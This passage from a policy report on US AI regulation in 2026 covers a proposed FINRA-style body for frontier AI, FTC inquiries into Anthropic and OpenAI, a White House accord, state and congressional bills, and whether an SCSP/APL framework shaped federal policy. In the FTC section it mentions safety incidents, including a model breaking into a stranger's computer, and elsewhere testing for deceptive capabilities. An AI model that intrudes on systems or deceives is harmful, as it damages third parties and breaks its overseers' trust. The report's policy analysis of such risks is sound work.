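The most prominent proposal of 2026 would give much of that central work to the industry. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory body that oversees US securities brokers. The brokerage industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

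Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

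The obvious worry is that the companies would be paying their own examiner. The Council's experts compare this to credit rating, where companies pay for the ratings of the bonds they issue, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They suggest that AI companies could pay for shared testing tools but not fund the people who define what "safe" means. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, as the experts point out, and a new agency would have the same problem.

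Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that FINRA works only because nearly a century of securities law and a government agency back it. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, along with industry standards, but an AI version would have no comparable body of law to enforce. This seems the strongest point against the proposal, because it applies even if the people running the new body are honest and competent.

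They want Congress to create an expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They say a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it governs new technology with laws written for other purposes. Their example is from June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models for a time after the Commerce Department applied export controls to them, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Existing powers were strong enough to stop a company, but the public had little way of knowing why officials used them or why they relented.

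The argument is less persuasive for fields that already have a capable regulator and a suitable law. For example, it is not a reason to take tumor-detecting software away from the FDA.

The FTC offers another test of existing powers. In April 2023 it joined three other federal bodies in a statement on applying existing law to automated systems. SCSP cited that statement when it urged regulators to use the powers they already had. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

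The FTC needed no new law to open these inquiries, and its remit already covers most sectors. But it is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to a company that misleads its customers than to a model that breaks into a stranger's computer. It also opened the inquiries only after the safety incidents it is asking about. So far, the inquiries show that an existing regulator can demand answers from AI developers, but not that it can make a model safer.

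### What the White House and Congress have proposed

The administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI companies, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that the idea of a national AI regulator was flawed.

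On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a voluntary accord instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu notes that the document refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

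Some states have gone further. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. In June 2026, House lawmakers from both parties proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

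Members of both parties followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors call the bill risk-based, as SCSP and APL call their framework, but its duties depend on the developer's size and are aimed at the few companies building the most advanced models. A small company that sells tumor-detecting software to hospitals would presumably not be covered, and the FDA would still have to decide how much attention that software deserves.

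## Who has used the framework, and did it influence policy?

There is no public sign that the FDA or any other regulator has used the framework to make such a decision. A few documents cite it, and SCSP wrote the most important of them. Some federal policies resemble it, but each more likely came from another source.

A citation shows only that someone knew about the framework. A policy's similarity to the framework is even weaker evidence of influence, because many people in Washington were working on the same problem in 2023. A policy that credits the framework would be good evidence, and a completed assessment by a regulator using the framework would be better.

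### Press and scholarship

SCSP began promoting the framework before releasing it. In the fall of 2023, its chief executive, Yll Bajraktari, told a Senate forum on AI that SCSP "will release a framework for identifying high consequence AI use cases" (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*). This was one sentence in a five-page statement that was mostly about research funding, visas for skilled workers and a proposed technology council in the White House.

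Axios covered the framework's release in November 2023. The short article quotes only Elluru and Tolbert, who worked for the two organizations that published the framework, so the coverage is not evidence of outside approval.

OODA Loop, a technology and security site, published a more favorable notice, *Assessing LLM Opportunities and "Highly Consequential" LLM Use Cases*. It calls the framework "best-in-class" but mostly reproduces the framework's text. It also wrongly introduces the framework as a guide to using large language models inside one's own organization.

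Web searches for the framework's title and two searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no academic paper that cites it.

Researchers at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University cover similar ground in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026). They ask experts in a given sector to describe AI uses on a worksheet with space for both positive and negative impacts. They began with six uses in financial services, such as drafting credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions, and expanded them into 107 detailed scenarios for testing AI systems.

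The existing collections of use cases that Choong and colleagues discuss come from two international organizations, the US government, Deloitte, Google and Amazon. SCSP is not among these sources, but that means little because its framework is a method for identifying use cases, not a collection of them. The registry that the framework proposes would have belonged among these collections if anyone had built it.

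### SCSP's memo to the president

In January 2025 SCSP published a set of memos for the incoming Trump administration. One of them, *AI Governance*, recommends that agencies give regulators "a framework, AI tools and specialized training" for finding the uses of AI that pose significant risks or opportunities. A footnote to the word "framework" cites the 2023 document.

In its 2025 memo, SCSP asked for a "minimalist regulatory approach" and made clearing regulatory bottlenecks its first objective, whereas in 2023 SCSP and APL had left regulators to choose among incentives, safeguards and bans. SCSP wanted faster permits and environmental reviews for power lines, nuclear facilities and chip factories. It also wanted American officials to push back against foreign AI rules that weigh more heavily on US companies.

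SCSP also proposed a "Rapid Review Program" to speed up approval of high-consequence projects in fields such as drug discovery and clean energy. SCSP modeled it on an FDA process that lets manufacturers get planned changes to a medical device's software approved in advance.

Under the framework, finding a use highly consequential gives a regulator a reason to look at it more closely, whereas under the memo it could be a reason to approve the use sooner. The two are compatible if the regulator has already scored the harms and found them small, but the memo doesn't mention scoring harms or the registry.

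SCSP hadn't reversed its position. It had warned about stifling innovation since 2022, and Elluru said when the framework came out that regulators neither could nor should regulate every use. The memo also proposes a new protection, an FTC officer responsible for children's safety online, though the officer would rely on companies to comply voluntarily. SCSP was presumably tailoring the memo to a new administration that wanted less regulation. Even so, a reader who knew the framework only from this memo would think it was a tool for deregulation.

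### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, held nine forums with more than 150 experts in late 2023 and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. The roadmap has a section called "High Impact Uses of AI", which sounds like SCSP's third principle, but the senators never mention the framework.

SCSP appears only in the lists of attendees. SCSP's Schmidt and Bajraktari both attended the first forum. Bajraktari also attended the forum on innovation, and Schmidt the one on national security. No one from SCSP or APL was among the sixteen participants in the forum on high-impact uses, which met on 1 November 2023, days before the framework came out.

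A month later, Schmidt recommended SCSP's military strategy by name in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, his contribution to the national security forum, but he didn't mention the framework. He suggested thresholds for AI based on what a model can do rather than on how people use it.

His attendance shows that SCSP's leaders had access to senators. The Working Group called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense and credited the figure to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had led and Bajraktari had run. Both men had repeated the figure in their statements. The Working Group gave the framework no similar credit.

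The senators also approached high-impact uses differently, going through fields such as finance, housing and health care instead of defining the term or proposing a way to score uses. They asked congressional committees to look for gaps in existing law and, if necessary, place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses". They suggested that Congress consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens.

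They came closest to SCSP on medicine. They wanted the health department, including the FDA, to have "the proper tools to weigh the benefits and risks" of AI products. The framework is meant to be such a tool and had been available for six months, but they didn't recommend it or any other.

In a separate section on safeguards, the senators noted that experts had proposed several ways to sort AI by risk, including by the amount of computation and by use case. They encouraged committees to consider a system based on capabilities instead. This is the best evidence that the framework didn't shape the roadmap, because the senators knew about its basic idea, sorting by use case, and preferred a different one.

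### The House task force

The House's bipartisan task force on AI published its report in December 2024. The report was closer to SCSP in one respect, since it favored sector-by-sector policy, with existing regulators using their current powers. In the announcement from Hakeem Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), a member of the task force says the report should help America lead in AI while putting "appropriate guardrails" in place.

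The task force's preference for sector regulators shouldn't be attributed to SCSP. The United States already regulated most technology by sector, so a task force that wanted to change little would have reached the same position without reading the framework. The preference also doesn't determine which AI uses those regulators should focus on.

### Federal rules for the government's own AI

The closest match in practice is a set of rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. Under these rules, agencies must identify their most consequential uses of AI and publish an inventory, much as SCSP and APL want regulators to do for industry.

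The dates make it unlikely that OMB borrowed from the framework. In a Federal Register notice of 3 November 2023, days before the framework appeared, OMB (2023) invited comments on draft rules for AI that affects people's rights or safety. SCSP could have submitted its framework before comments closed on 5 December. But the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, kept the focus on rights and safety. It also named categories of AI that OMB presumed to affect them, the kind of list that SCSP and APL were trying to move away from.

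In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category of "high-impact AI". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes this category as a merger of the two old ones, which is a simpler explanation than SCSP's influence. The timing does suggest influence, because SCSP had urged the administration to concentrate on "high-impact applications" three months earlier, but the phrase "high-impact" was already in common use, as the title of the Senate forum shows.

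The two schemes differ in most of what matters to a regulator:

| | SCSP and APL framework | OMB's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI | Any AI in the regulator's field | Federal agencies' own AI |
| How a use qualifies | The regulator scores it against thresholds of its own | It is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety |
| Role of benefits | A large benefit can be enough | Only effects on rights or safety count |
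| What follows | Nothing, until the regulator acts | Required precautions, such as testing before use |

The definition of high-impact AI comes from Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. According to ML Strategies (2025), the definition covers areas including education, housing, insurance, credit and employment.

OMB still presumes that some uses are high-impact. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that in health care these include AI that affects a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Software that looks for tumors in a veterans' hospital would therefore count as high-impact before anyone scored it. In this respect OMB's method is more like the EU's Annex III than like the framework. Officials don't have to calculate a score, and they can't let low scores on other factors offset the risk of a fatal error. But the rules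 apply only to government, so they wouldn't cover a private hospital that bought the same software.

### What the federal inventory shows

OMB published its latest inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, were in use or on trial.

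Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department classed 59% of its uses as high-impact, compared with about 7% for all other agencies combined. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the department runs hospitals. But GovExec found that the department's high-impact uses also include a voice bot for a call center, and FedScoop reports that agencies vary substantially in what they disclose as high-impact.

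These agencies all used the same definition and the same set of presumptions. Regulators who set their own thresholds and weights, as the framework allows, would probably vary at least as much.

The inventory also suggests what a registry would leave out. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can omit national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets an agency simply certify that it uses some ordinary commercial software products, but the agency must report every high-impact use individually. This approach would suit SCSP's registry well because it saves the detail for the uses that matter most.

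### Adoption by regulators

The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists the AI that the Federal Reserve's own Board uses. It isn't the registry that SCSP and APL proposed, because it leaves out the AI used by the banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. Someone whose bank relied on software to refuse them a loan couldn't look that software up. The Board publishes the list every year under M-25-21 and a law from 2020, the year before Schmidt founded SCSP.

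Web searches for the framework's title, and for testimony and public comments about it, found no regulator that had applied the method and no registry built on it. The searches did not cover agency dockets, where regulators keep public comments on proposed rules, so they could have missed a mention there. An agency could also have tried the scoring privately.

However, a regulator that followed the framework in full would have published its classifications, and SCSP would have had good reason to publicize the first such case. In January 2025, fourteen months after the release, SCSP was still asking agencies to equip regulators with a framework, and it didn't name any agency that had done so.
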